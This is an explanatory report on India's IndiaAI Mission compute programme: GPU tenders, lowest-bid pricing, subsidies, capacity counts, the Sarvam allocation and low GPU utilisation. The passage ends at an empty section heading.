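# The IndiaAI compute portal and India's subsidised GPU programme

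## The 10,000-GPU target and the first price list, March 2024 to January 2025

The Indian government subsidises hourly access to AI chips for startups, researchers and public bodies. The scheme is the compute arm of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year national AI programme that the Union Cabinet approved on 7 March 2024. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs the Mission through a unit called IndiaAI. Private cloud and data-centre companies own most of the chips. They bid a price per hour and offer the chips through a government portal, and the state pays part of an approved user's bill.

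The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. A GPU performs thousands of simple calculations in parallel, which suits the matrix multiplications that make up nearly all the work of training and running an AI model. Indian official counts also include similar accelerators, such as Intel's Gaudi and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia. GPUs are rented by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour, so eight GPUs rented for a day come to 192 GPU-hours.

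Training a large model takes many GPUs at once. The model's parameters, and the working data that training keeps for each of them, do not fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would need decades or centuries to do the arithmetic. Developers therefore split the work across hundreds or thousands of GPUs, which must exchange results after each step before starting the next, so slow links delay the whole group. Two thousand GPUs in one hall with fast connections can train a large model, while the same number spread over ten companies' data centres is useful mainly for smaller jobs. According to Daily Excelsior's *Global AI race*, China's DeepSeek was trained on 2,000 GPUs and GPT-4 on 25,000. Running 2,000 GPUs for thirty days uses 1.44 million GPU-hours.

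The Mission has an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore (a crore is ten million). *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament by MeitY, puts compute's share at ₹4,563.36 crore, which is 44% of the total and more than twice the share of any other component. The target was "10,000 or more" GPUs. With 10,000 GPUs, the compute budget comes to about ₹45.6 lakh per GPU (a lakh is 100,000), or roughly ₹104 for every hour of the Mission's five years.

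### Renting instead of buying

India already owned some AI hardware. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) lists 656 Nvidia A100s in two linked public systems, AIRAWAT and PARAM Siddhi, and 1,132 GPUs at various stages of commissioning under the National Supercomputing Mission. A government that buys chips pays the full price upfront and bears the risk that they will sit idle or become outdated. The second risk is considerable because Nvidia releases a new generation about every two years.

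For the much larger IndiaAI purchase, the ministry chose a public-private partnership. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wanted to harness "the efficiencies of the industry", according to The Indian Express' *India may start procuring AI GPUS in next two-three months* (2024). Price was also a problem. NDTV reported an estimate that renting a cloud GPU cost twice as much in India as in countries with large stocks of GPUs.

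IndiaAI used empanelment, a legal arrangement in which the government approves a company to supply a service at agreed rates without promising to buy any. The request to bidders was not a procurement, as Inc42 noted when it appeared, and IndiaAI kept the right to approve users. The provider therefore bears the capital risk, because it pays for the chips, the building and the power but earns revenue from the programme only when approved users rent time. The state risks its share of those users' bills.

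A compromise between the two was under consideration for a while. In October 2024, Vajiram & Ravi's *India AI Mission* (2024), a coaching institute's summary of press coverage, still described the plan as a partnership with 50% viability gap funding, a public grant towards the capital cost of a project that would not pay for itself. This would have shifted up to half of the capital risk to the state. The January 2025 announcement instead offered to subsidise users' costs.

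This arrangement favours companies that already have chips. A company that must first borrow to buy them has no guarantee of demand, and the price it can charge can fall but not rise. Each quarter IndiaAI invites new bids, which must be "same or lower than the existing L1 rates" (L1 is the lowest price bid), according to the request quoted in Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads*. The worry persisted into the fourth round of bidding, when companies complained that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*.

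### The terms of the request

IndiaAI published its request for empanelment on 16 August 2024. The official notice, *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024), required providers to supply compute, networking, storage and a software stack for 36 months, with an extension by mutual agreement. More than 50 service providers came to the pre-bid meeting at the end of August. Smaller providers objected that the entry conditions shut them out, and the ministry relaxed several of those conditions in documents dated 27 September, as Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* reported.

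| Condition | August 2024 | After 27 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover, lead bidder | ₹100 crore | ₹50 crore |
| Annual turnover, other consortium members | ₹50 crore | ₹25 crore |
| AI compute units on the bidder's cloud | 1,000 | 1,000, with up to six months to install them against a bank guarantee |
| Minimum speed per unit in 16-bit arithmetic | 300 trillion operations a second | 150 trillion |
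| Minimum memory per unit | 40 GB | 24 GB |

The new minimum hardware requirement changed which chips could count towards the target. The old minimum matched Nvidia's A100, a training chip from 2020. Amazon's accelerators, with 32 GB of memory, and Nvidia's L4, a small 24 GB card for running trained models, would not have met it. All of these appear on the January price list.

Other clauses were stricter. SME Connect's *Small Companies can now chase India's giant AI dreams* (2024), which reproduces an Economic Times report, describes a bank guarantee of ₹1 crore for every 10 GPUs not yet in place, which the bidder would forfeit if it failed to produce a purchase order within three months of empanelment. Sumant Parimal of the advisory firm Innogress Ventures thought that only very large bidders could take such a risk while Nvidia controlled most of the supply. The data centres had to be in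 India, and their total power use could not exceed 1.35 times that of their computing equipment. Bidders also had to follow the Make in India sourcing rules and show prior experience in AI services.

In the technical scoring, a bidder earned one mark for every 20 compute units above 50, up to a maximum of 15 marks at 350 units. Sunil Gupta, chief executive of Yotta Data Services, welcomed this as a reward for companies that had taken early risks. Yotta was one of them. It had ordered 16,000 Nvidia H100s and already had 4,000 running.

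### Nineteen bidders and 18,693 GPUs

After several extensions, bidding closed on 28 November 2024. IndiaAI opened the technical proposals on 2 December and named 19 bidders. The evaluators checked them for eligibility and invited 13 to present, and 10 remained after the presentations. They opened the ten remaining bidders' financial bids on 22 January 2025, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), the 30 January press release that made the prices public. The ten were CMS Computers, CtrlS Datacenters, E2E Networks, Jio Platforms, Locuz Enterprise Solutions, NxtGen, Orient Technologies, Tata Communications, Vensysco Technologies and Yotta.

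Together they offered 18,693 GPUs, nearly twice the target. According to CIOTechOutlook's *India Advances AI Mission with Indigenous Models and Enhanced GPU Power* (2025), Vaishnaw said these included 12,896 Nvidia H100s and 1,480 H200s, which are H100s with more and faster memory. These two chips, both fit for training large models, made up about 77% of the total. The rest ranged from AMD's MI300X, a rival to Nvidia's training chips, down to the L4. Vaishnaw described all 18,693 as "empanelled", but they were still offers, and most of the companies had yet to accept the price they would have to rent them at.

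### How the lowest bid sets the price

The ministry divided the bids into 30 categories by chip and by unit size (one GPU, or four, eight or more together). Each category has four rental periods: on demand, one month, six months and twelve months. The lowest bid in each category becomes the rate, called the L1 price. IndiaAI empanels the lowest bidder first, and any other bidder in the category can join by matching its price.

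Orders go to the lowest bidder until its capacity runs out. According to Kumar (2025), in *India's AI Ambitions Gain Traction as MeitY Awards Tender*, the next lowest bidder then takes over, but Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress* reports that the remaining companies take orders in rotation. E2E bid lowest on the SXM version of the H100, which manufacturers build into tightly linked eight-GPU servers. It had committed 700 H100s, while Yotta had offered 8,192. Gupta said in CIO Insider's *IT Ministry Issues Letters of Intent to Bidders* (2025) that Yotta could offer its own "as soon as E2E exhausts" its 700. E2E's bid thus set the rate for Yotta, which was by far the largest provider in the round but not the lowest bidder in any GPU category.

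The ministry sent letters of intent on 7 February 2025 and gave bidders until the middle of the month to match the lowest (L1) rates, but not all of them did. MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), an answer to parliament of 21 March, lists 14,517 GPUs offered at L1 rates, 4,176 fewer than in January. More than half of the difference came from 2,400 H100s on which the Indian resellers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) declined to match the lowest bid, according to CIO Insider's *IndiaAI Mission to Install 14,000 GPUs for Compute Capacity* (2025). Locuz, one of those resellers, had bid ₹9,966 an hour for a unit of eight PCIe H100s, while E2E had bid ₹1,360 for eight SXM H100s. Locuz would have had to cut its price by 86% to match E2E's.

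The larger number stayed in circulation. In March 2025 a Press Information Bureau backgrounder still described a common computing facility "equipped with 18,693" GPUs and set it against DeepSeek's 2,000. There was no single facility. The chips sat, or were to sit, in the data centres of ten companies, and the largest group of H100s under one owner was Yotta's 8,192. Nor did all of them exist yet. About 10,000 of the GPUs at L1 rates were already available, by CIO Insider's count, while companies such as Jio and CtrlS still had to buy some 4,000. (A figure of 14,461 "installed" GPUs, which MeitY gave parliament in February, refers to the original 18,693 and has nothing to do with the 14,517.)

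### The price list

The table below lists five of the chips in the annex that the Press Information Bureau published with the announcement. Prices are in rupees per GPU-hour for a single GPU, before any subsidy.

| GPU | On demand | Lowest bidder | 12 months | Lowest bidder | "Market price", on demand | Stated discount, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 170.00 | E2E | 130.00 | E2E | 480.00 | 65% |
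| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140.00 | NxtGen | 100.00 | NxtGen | 645.00 | 78% |
| AMD MI300X | 210.28 | Jio | 185.00 | CtrlS | 378.00 | 44% |
| Nvidia L40S | 75.00 | NxtGen | 50.00 | NxtGen | 355.55 | 79% |
| Nvidia L4 | 50.00 | E2E | 25.00 | E2E | 221.08 | 77% |

Prices do not follow performance. The H200 is a better chip than the H100 but costs less, because NxtGen happened to bid low on it. NxtGen's chief executive, A. S. Rajgopal, told the ministry that it should not pay high prices for weak chips and that nobody would take the A100 and the L4. He was selling the H200, but his complaint about prices is fair for the A100, an older chip whose 80 GB version costs ₹151 on demand, more than an H200.

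MeitY gave the average L1 price as ₹115.85 per GPU-hour in February and ₹115 in March, without explaining how it weighted the average. The figure is lower than any H100 SXM rate on the list, so it is a poor guide to what training a large model costs. At ₹115 an hour, the budget of ₹4,563.36 crore would pay the full rent for about 9,000 GPUs running continuously for five years, or for more GPUs if users pay part of the cost.

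### How large the discounts are

The most striking discount in the annex is 88%, for a unit of eight H100 SXMs at ₹1,360 an hour. It is based on a "market price" of ₹11,208.48, or ₹1,401 per GPU, but the same annex gives a market price of ₹480 for one H100 SXM. Measured against eight times that price, ₹3,840, the discount is 65%, the same as for a single GPU, because E2E's price for eight is eight times its price for one.

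The inflated figure probably came from AWS. The annex lists the same figure, ₹11,208.48, as the market price of eight H100 PCIe chips. The lowest bidder for those chips was Locuz, an AWS reseller. Its on-demand bids are all about 11% below the listed market price, which is consistent with a fixed reseller discount. If so, the ministry compared E2E's bid for the eight-GPU unit with the list price of a much more expensive cloud provider.

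Other market prices look no more independent. For eight MI300Xs and eight L4s from Jio, and for a single H100 PCIe from CtrlS, the market price is one and a half times the winning bid in every rental period where that company bid lowest, so the discount is always 33.33%. Prices gathered from a real market would be unlikely to keep the same ratio every time, so the bidders probably supplied them.

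The ministry reported an average discount of 42%. A simple average of the 120 discounts in the annex gives the same figure, which suggests that the ministry weighted every line equally, regardless of how many chips it covered. Correcting the H100 anomaly lowers the average by less than one percentage point. Comparing the rates with prices abroad instead of Indian market prices makes a much larger difference. If Indian cloud prices were double those abroad, as NDTV reported, an H100 SXM with an Indian market price of ₹480 would have cost about ₹240 elsewhere, and E2E's ₹170 was about 29% below that.

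## The portal opens and the count passes 34,000, February 2025 to March 2026

Vaishnaw opened the IndiaAI Compute Portal on 6 March 2025, according to Northeast Herald's *Ashwini Vaishnaw launches AI Compute Portal* (2025). Providers were then offering 14,517 GPUs at L1 rates. A year later the official count was 38,231. MeitY calls these GPUs "onboarded", meaning that a provider has agreed to offer them but may not have bought them yet.

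| Date | Official count | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 14,517 | First-round GPUs at L1 rates |
| 30 May 2025 | 34,333 | First round now 18,417, plus 15,916 from the second |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | 48 more |
| March 2026 | 38,231 | 3,850 more, from the third round |

### Reconciling the counts

The second round brought the largest increase. The Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) names seven bidders: Cyfuture India, Ishan Infotech, Locuz, Netmagic IT Services, Sify Digital Services, Vensysco and Yotta. Locuz, Vensysco and Yotta were already providers, so the round added four companies and brought the total to 14. Yotta offered 8,192 Nvidia B200s, the generation after the H100 and H200, and these made up more than half of the round's GPUs.

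The first-round total had also grown by 3,900 since March, and the release does not explain why. Some AWS resellers that had refused the L1 rates probably accepted them later. CMS Computers and Orient, which both offer Amazon's own chips, did not bid in the second round, yet an undated table on IndiaAI's portal lists 700 H100s from each. The 48 GPUs that appeared between May and July are probably Cyfuture's. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* put Cyfuture's commitment at 1,184 in June 2025, which is 48 fewer than the 1,232 in the portal's table.

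Aryan (2025), in *India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight*, reported that officials expected the third round to bring the total to about 46,000 GPUs, an increase of nearly 12,000. The round added 3,850, about a third of that. Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI's chief executive, gave the breakdown in Telecomlive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*: 1,300 H100s from Locuz, 50 Google chips from Ishan and 2,500 units from Sify (1,000 Google chips, 800 H200s and 700 L4s). No new company joined, and Vensysco lowered its prices but added no GPUs.

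The Google chips are tensor processing units (TPUs), accelerators that Google designs and rents out through its cloud. The 3,850 includes all 1,050 of them, because 34,381 plus 3,850 is exactly 38,231. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026) therefore counts them twice when it advertises "38,000 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs".

The undated table on the portal has a higher total, 45,081. Two companies account for nearly all of the difference of 6,850. Ishan's TPUs rise from 50 to 4,548, and E2E's GPUs rise from the 1,256 it had committed in June 2025 to 3,401, mostly through H200s. The two companies could have added these between tenders, since the ministry planned to accept GPUs at any time after the third round from companies that matched the lowest price.

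The same table shows that the providers have invested unevenly. Yotta accounts for 17,408 units, or 39%. With no guaranteed orders, seven of the 14 companies offer between 1,000 and 1,080 units, at or just above the minimum of 1,000 that the tender required of each bidder. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), a news agency's summary of an answer to parliament, reports that a fifteenth provider had joined by August 2026 but does not name it.

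### How many were installed

About 17,300 GPUs had been installed by mid-June 2025, half of the 34,333 on offer. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported the figure from a 16 June meeting at which Singh reviewed progress with the providers. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* and Inc42 give details for six companies.

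| Provider | GPUs offered by June 2025 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta | 9,216 in the first round, 8,192 in the second | "50%" installed, with 1,812 H100s commissioned for users or as spares |
| E2E | 1,256 | All available, by its own account |
| NxtGen | About 1,080 | 51% installed, the rest due by 30 June |
| Cyfuture | 1,184 | 80 installed |
| Jio | 1,020 | None installed, chips on order |
| CtrlS | About 1,000 | None confirmed, purchase orders shown |

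Yotta's 50% is hard to interpret. Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission* reported that the company pledged 8,192 H100s and 1,024 L40S cards in the first round. The government had ordered only 4,096 H100s for the startup Sarvam and 200 for Bhashini, the state's language-translation programme. The 50% may refer to those orders, which would make it less than a quarter of Yotta's pledge. Another 2,592 H100s for Sarvam were due by 10 July.

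The total of 17,300 is also hard to reach from these figures. If Yotta had installed only the 1,812 GPUs it had commissioned, the companies in the table had about 3,700 in total. The other eight providers would have had to supply 13,600, but they had offered only about 11,400. If Yotta had installed half of its first-round pledge, the eight would still have needed about 95% of the GPUs they had offered to be running. That is possible, because several of them resell AWS or Google Cloud, which may already have had the chips in their Indian data centres.

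Jio and CtrlS told IndiaAI that they had until 7 August 2025, six months after their letters of intent. Jio was buying 752 H200s and 268 MI300Xs. It is unclear whether either company met the deadline. The portal's table still lists Jio with 1,000 GPUs and CtrlS with 1,004, but these are the numbers offered, and the table doesn't show how many were installed. The best hint that Jio installed its GPUs is that Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* lists Jamnagar among the programme's data-centre locations. Jio's parent, Reliance, has its main AI data-centre project there. There is no similar hint for CtrlS.

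### Applying for GPU time

An applicant logs in through a government identity service, such as DigiLocker, and registers as a type of user. IndiaAI's eligibility page lists different criteria for each type. A researcher needs an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent AI journal. A startup needs recognition from the industry department, experience in AI, and either annual revenue of ₹50 lakh or funding of ₹1 crore. Students and early-stage startups have separate categories. Government bodies apply with a letter from a senior officer.

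After an official verifies the documents, the applicant submits a project proposal and a draft bill. The proposal covers the technical approach and expected impact. For the draft bill, the applicant picks chips and rental periods from the price list, estimates the hours and states whether the project needs a subsidy.

How a request is approved depends on its size and on the subsidy. According to IndiaAI's FAQ, the portal automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, and the Programme Monitoring and Evaluation Committee (PMEC) reviews larger ones. The Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, repeats this rule in its commentary *Democratising Compute in India* (2026).

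The full end-user policy is stricter. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science whose project is supported by Amazon Web Services, summarises it in a July 2026 brief. Only senior researchers and IndiaAI fellows can get automatic allocation, and only for unsubsidised requests of up to 5,000 GPU-hours and 50 GPUs. Students, faculty and early-stage researchers need an endorsement from their institution, and startups need clearance from a centre under the ministry's startup agency. Every request for a subsidy, however small, goes to PMEC. This is consistent with the portal's own answers, one of which lists "whether a subsidy is sought" among the factors in allocation.

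PMEC scores each project on its clarity, national importance and social benefit, and on the team's experience. It then decides how many GPUs to grant and what percentage of the cost the state will pay. Applicants submit between the 1st and the 25th of each month, and PMEC publishes its list on the 10th of the following month or the next working day. An applicant who misses the 25 March deadline by a day has to wait until 1 April to apply and hears on about 10 May instead of about 10 April.

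An approval lapses unless the user starts within 30 days. The portal's public list of allocations, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, includes a column for these deadlines. The limit stops users from reserving scarce chips before their data and code are ready, but a team whose preparation takes longer than planned can lose its approval. Once the work begins, the provider bills the user for whatever the subsidy does not cover.

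### What the user pays

The state pays up to 40% of the approved cost, so users pay at least 60% of the L1 price. In the second round, Cyfuture had cut the on-demand L1 price for the H100 from ₹170 to ₹153 per GPU-hour. Sixty per cent of that is ₹91.80, which is the ₹92 that Vaishnaw quoted in a July 2025 reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house.

Cyfuture was the lowest bidder in every category it entered, and it seems to have based its bids on the first-round rates. Its bids for the H100 SXM, the L40S and the 80 GB A100 are each exactly 10% below those rates, and its bid for the MI300X is exactly 20% below. Such round discounts are weak evidence of what a GPU costs to run. Cyfuture also risked little on the H100, because it offers only 168 of the 16,496 H100s in the portal's table. The AWS resellers' prices fell much further. Vensysco bid ₹2,008 an hour for eight PCIe H100s, 80% less than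 Locuz had asked for the same unit in January.

Official statements more often advertise a lower price of about ₹65 per GPU-hour. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, cited it in parliament in March 2026, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). A Press Information Bureau document of February 2026 offers "more than 38,000 high-end GPUs" at that price. Vaishnaw called it an average in July 2025, but the government has not published what it averages over.

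With a full subsidy, a user price of ₹65 implies an average L1 price of about ₹108. PIB's May 2025 list gives individual prices for thirteen chips. Their on-demand rates average about ₹138, or ₹83 after the subsidy, and their one-month rates average ₹120, or ₹72 after the subsidy. To reach ₹65, the ministry must have included the cheaper six- and twelve-month rates or given extra weight to small chips. It cannot have weighted the on-demand rates by the GPU quantities in the portal's table, because that average would be about ₹175, or ₹105 after the subsidy. This calculation excludes the TPUs, which have no price in the list.

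IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, a guide to choosing chips, lists each chip's on-demand price as of 13 March 2026 and its suggested uses. The user prices below assume the full 40% subsidy.

| GPU | L1 price (₹ per GPU-hour) | User price (₹) | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 | 44.86 | 27 | Signature detection, running small language models |
| Nvidia L40S | 67.50 | 41 | Face verification, running medium models |
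| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 135.90 | 82 | Analysing X-rays and satellite images |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140.00 | 84 | Summarising documents, adapting speech models |
| Nvidia H100 SXM, in units of eight | 153.00 | 92 | Training models of 70 to 100 billion parameters |
| AMD MI300X | 168.22 | 101 | Language models that need much memory |
| Nvidia B200 SXM | 323.00 | 194 | Training models for images and text |

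Only the L4 and the L40S cost less than ₹65, and neither is a chip for training large models. The B200, the newest Nvidia chip on the list, costs three times that. Long commitments bring some training chips below the average. An H200 at the first-round twelve-month rate of ₹100 would cost the user ₹60, but an H100 would still cost ₹78 at its first-round twelve-month rate of ₹130.

A small training job shows how the bill works. Suppose a startup wants one unit of eight H100s for 25 days.

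- The job uses 8 × 24 × 25 = 4,800 GPU-hours.
- At the L1 price of ₹153, the compute costs ₹734,400.
- With a 40% subsidy, the state pays ₹293,760 and the startup pays ₹440,640.

The job is under 5,000 GPU-hours, but the startup still has to wait for PMEC because it wants the subsidy. It would also do well to ask for a full month, since the five extra days add only about ₹23,000 to its share of the cost. At Cyfuture's one-month rate of ₹134.10 per GPU-hour, thirty days come to 5,760 GPU-hours, and the startup would pay about ₹463,450.

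### Whether model builders pay less

In June 2025, press reports said the state would pay all compute costs for companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The 40% limit would apply only to other work, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, which relied on a Moneycontrol report. The source was an unnamed person "directly familiar with the development". The claim doesn't fit the article's own figures, in which Sarvam, the largest recipient, had a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore on a project cost of ₹246.71 crore, or 40%.

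The official accounts do not mention 100% either. According to the Centre for Society and Policy's summary, the end-user policy lets PMEC approve up to 40%. PIB's *India AI Stack* describes support for sovereign models of "up to 25% of compute costs", provided through a mix of grants and equity.

The mention of equity may explain part of the confusion. Sarvam's subsidised compute was not simply a grant, because the company gave the government debentures in return that must convert into shares, according to The Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The conversion was expected to leave the state with 1–2% of the company. The same article puts the state's share of GPU costs at up to 40%, which is the safer figure for Sarvam on the available evidence. The state could in principle finance all of a model builder's compute and recover some of the value as shares,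 which a source might loosely call a 100% subsidy, but no published rule describes such an arrangement.

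## Who received GPU time, how much was used, and the new terms of October 2026

By 25 March 2026 the government had approved 190 projects for GPU time. A report by the news agency IANS, carried by Ommcom News, gives their division among user groups. The table sets those projects beside the users who had registered on the portal by November 2025, as counted by the Centre for Society and Policy. (MSMEs are micro, small and medium enterprises.)

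| Group | Registered users, November 2025 | Approved projects, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government bodies | 42 | 78 |
| Startups and MSMEs | 33 | 46 |
| Early-stage startups | 22 | 30 |
| Researchers and academic institutions | 62 | 27 |
| Students | 22 | 5 |
| Early-stage researchers | 9 | 4 |
| IndiaAI fellows | 4 | None listed |
| Total | 194 | 190 |

Government bodies had 41% of the projects, about as many as all the startups and small companies together. Academics were the largest group of registered users but had fewer than one project for every two of them, and students had even fewer per registered user. Both groups need an endorsement from their institution and must cover at least 60% of the cost, which may be why so few of those who registered had a project.

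By the summer the total had risen to 237 projects and 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) approved GPU-hours, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. The ministers did not break down the new total by group in their replies.

The projects also differ greatly in size, which a count of them does not show. According to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a repost of a 2025 news report, one early-stage researcher received a subsidy of ₹113.60 on a project costing ₹284. Nearly ₹99 crore of the ₹111 crore that IndiaAI had allocated by then went to one company, Sarvam AI.

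### Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs

Sarvam is a Bengaluru startup that the government picked from 67 applicants to build a large language model. It was to have 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. Yotta supplied the chips. Outlook Business put the bill at ₹246.71 crore and the subsidy at ₹98.68 crore, and these figures fit the programme's price list:

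- 4,096 GPUs running for six months use about 17.9 million GPU-hours.
- The bill therefore comes to about ₹138 per GPU-hour, between the first-round H100 rates of ₹170 on demand and ₹130 for twelve months.
- The subsidy is 40% of the bill, or ₹55 per GPU-hour. The other ₹148 crore works out at ₹83 per GPU-hour.

Sarvam used the chips. In a case study of its customer, NVIDIA describes "near-linear" scaling across more than 4,096 H100s, meaning that training sped up almost in proportion to the number of GPUs.

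The debentures Sarvam gave the government in return are due to convert into shares during the company's 2026 funding round, and the conversion price will determine how many shares the government gets. According to the Free Press Journal, an official said the state must receive some form of value for support given under the Mission.

The expected stake of 1–2% is a clue to how much the state really paid. In the same round the IT company HCLTech agreed to pay ₹1,427.25 crore for 10.46% of Sarvam, according to PropNewsTime's *Sarvam secures fresh capital to deepen India's sovereign AI capabilities*. That values the whole company at about ₹13,600 crore. At HCLTech's price:

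| Amount converted into shares | ₹ crore | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| The 40% subsidy | 98.68 | 0.7% |
| The other 60% of the bill | 148.03 | 1.1% |
| The whole bill | 246.71 | 1.8% |

The subsidy alone would reach 1% only if the debentures converted at a price about 28% below HCLTech's, which is possible because early backers often get a discount. Alternatively, the state may have financed the whole bill, some or all of it in exchange for shares, which would explain the press reports of a 100% subsidy for model builders.

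Another figure also suggests that Sarvam's subsidy may have covered more than 40% of its bill. Tarry Singh, who runs an AI advisory firm, writes in *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (2026) that the largest award to a model builder, ₹1,058.52 crore for the BharatGen consortium, was about four times the next highest. If the next highest was Sarvam's, it was close to Sarvam's whole bill of ₹246.71 crore and far above the 40% subsidy of ₹98.68 crore. The 40% figure is still the only one backed by a published rule, but it looks less certain for Sarvam.

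### What the sanctioned hours leave out

Sarvam's 17.9 million GPU-hours are nearly twice the 9.3 million that the government says it sanctioned for all 237 projects. The official figure must count something narrower, which neither minister defined in their reply.

The subsidy figures rule out a difference of units as the explanation. The portal rents out eight-GPU servers at a price per server-hour, so if officials had counted each server-hour as one hour, Sarvam's allocation would shrink to 2.2 million hours and fit within the total. But a copy of IndiaAI's list of allocations from May 2026 gives a total subsidy of ₹1,325.87 crore, or about ₹1,420 for each of the 9.3 million hours. Eight H100s cost only ₹1,224 an hour before any subsidy, and a 40% subsidy on that would be ₹490.

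The 9.3 million hours more likely exclude the companies building foundation models, which the ministers' replies list separately. The remaining projects would then average about 39,000 GPU-hours each, or eight GPUs for a little under seven months, which is plausible for a research group or government department. Their subsidies would total around ₹50 crore, and nearly all of the ₹1,325.87 crore would belong to the model builders. BharatGen's award is large enough to account for most of that if it is mainly compute. This is an inference from the totals, which MeitY could confirm or refute by publishing the hours for each project.

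### One GPU in five in use

The number of projects and the hours sanctioned don't show how many GPUs were in use. The best figures on this come from a letter IndiaAI sent to providers, which The Economic Times reported in early March 2026. According to telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out*, which summarises a report on the subject, users were running only a fifth of the GPUs. MeitY has not published the exact counts, but they are available second-hand from the website veda.ng, which credits them to The Economic Times.

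| Status | GPUs | Share of committed |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by providers | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| Utilised by users | 7,418 | 22% |

Of the 25,681 GPUs not in use, 20,461 had not been assigned to anyone, and the other 5,220 had been assigned to users who were not running them. The main failure was therefore in matching chips to users, more than in slow starts by approved users. At the average L1 price of ₹115 an hour, the unused GPUs would have earned their owners about ₹7 crore a day. Not all of that was necessarily lost income, because some of the chips may not have been installed and others may have been rented to private customers.

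The letter's figure of 12,638 assigned GPUs is much lower than the 22,754 that the portal showed as allocated in November 2025, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. The portal's figure is probably cumulative, so eight GPUs assigned to one user for a month and to another the next month would count as sixteen. It may also include approvals that lapsed because the user did not start within 30 days. The letter's figure is the better guide to demand at a given moment.

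One large customer can greatly change the number of GPUs in use. Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs equal more than half of the total in use in March, but its six months, counted from the last deliveries due in July 2025, would have ended around January. If Sarvam had finished before the letter was written, use could have been far higher a few months earlier.

### Why the chips were idle

telecomlive gives three causes: providers took a long time to deploy their GPUs, the allocation process was slow, and the companies that wanted GPUs were short of money. There is independent support for each. Jio and CtrlS had installed none of theirs by June 2025, as Inc42 reported, and the committee that approves subsidies decides only once a month.

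Even after the full subsidy, GPU time is expensive for a small company. Eight H100s for 25 days cost a startup about ₹4.4 lakh. That is nearly 9% of annual revenue for a company with the minimum qualifying revenue of ₹50 lakh a year, and the job may have to be repeated.

*India's AI compute race* (Akshita Singh, 2026) includes interviews with consultants and researchers who had other complaints. Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions objected to short contracts and uncertain prices. AI companies often promise customers a fixed long-term price, so a sudden rise in the cost of compute reduces their profit margin. The L1 price can only fall between quarterly rounds, but a startup may have to pay a commercial rate once its subsidised allocation ends.

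Kate also mentioned a seven-day limit on leases for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on specialised data. A run that outlasts its lease has to stop and resume elsewhere. The limit cannot apply to everyone, since the price list includes terms of up to twelve months and Sarvam had a six-month lease. He also put the subsidy at 40–60% of the cost, above the official maximum of 40%, so the seven-day limit needs confirmation from an official document.

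He said more than 60% of the startups that ask for access want GPUs for inference, or running a finished model for customers. Training still uses about 80% of the GPU-hours. A monthly approval cycle and a subsidy tied to a project suit training much better, because a training job has an end and an applicant can describe it in a project proposal. A chatbot needs GPUs for as long as it has customers, and the number it needs changes from hour to hour.

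Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, was more concerned with reliability. He cited failures at AIRAWAT, the public AI supercomputer, and said researchers need service guarantees they can plan around. AIRAWAT is not one of the private clouds on the portal, so its failures are weak evidence about Yotta or E2E. The portal requires providers to meet service-level agreements, but how often they miss them is not public.

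The people Singh interviewed disagreed about who should get the GPUs. Subbarao thought a first-come-first-served system would favour institutions practised at writing proposals, and wanted researchers in language technology and AI safety to have a basic allowance with little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY wanted a few strong teams to get many GPUs each. The programme supports many projects, as Subbarao's model would, but the way it divides the money is already much closer to Balaji's.

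The government did not directly dispute the figures in public. On 6 March, Abhishek Singh said that India could need as many as 200,000 GPUs as millions more people take up AI (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*). That forecast may prove right, but it does not explain why 20,461 existing GPUs had no user. By October, a senior official had conceded to Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

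### The money released

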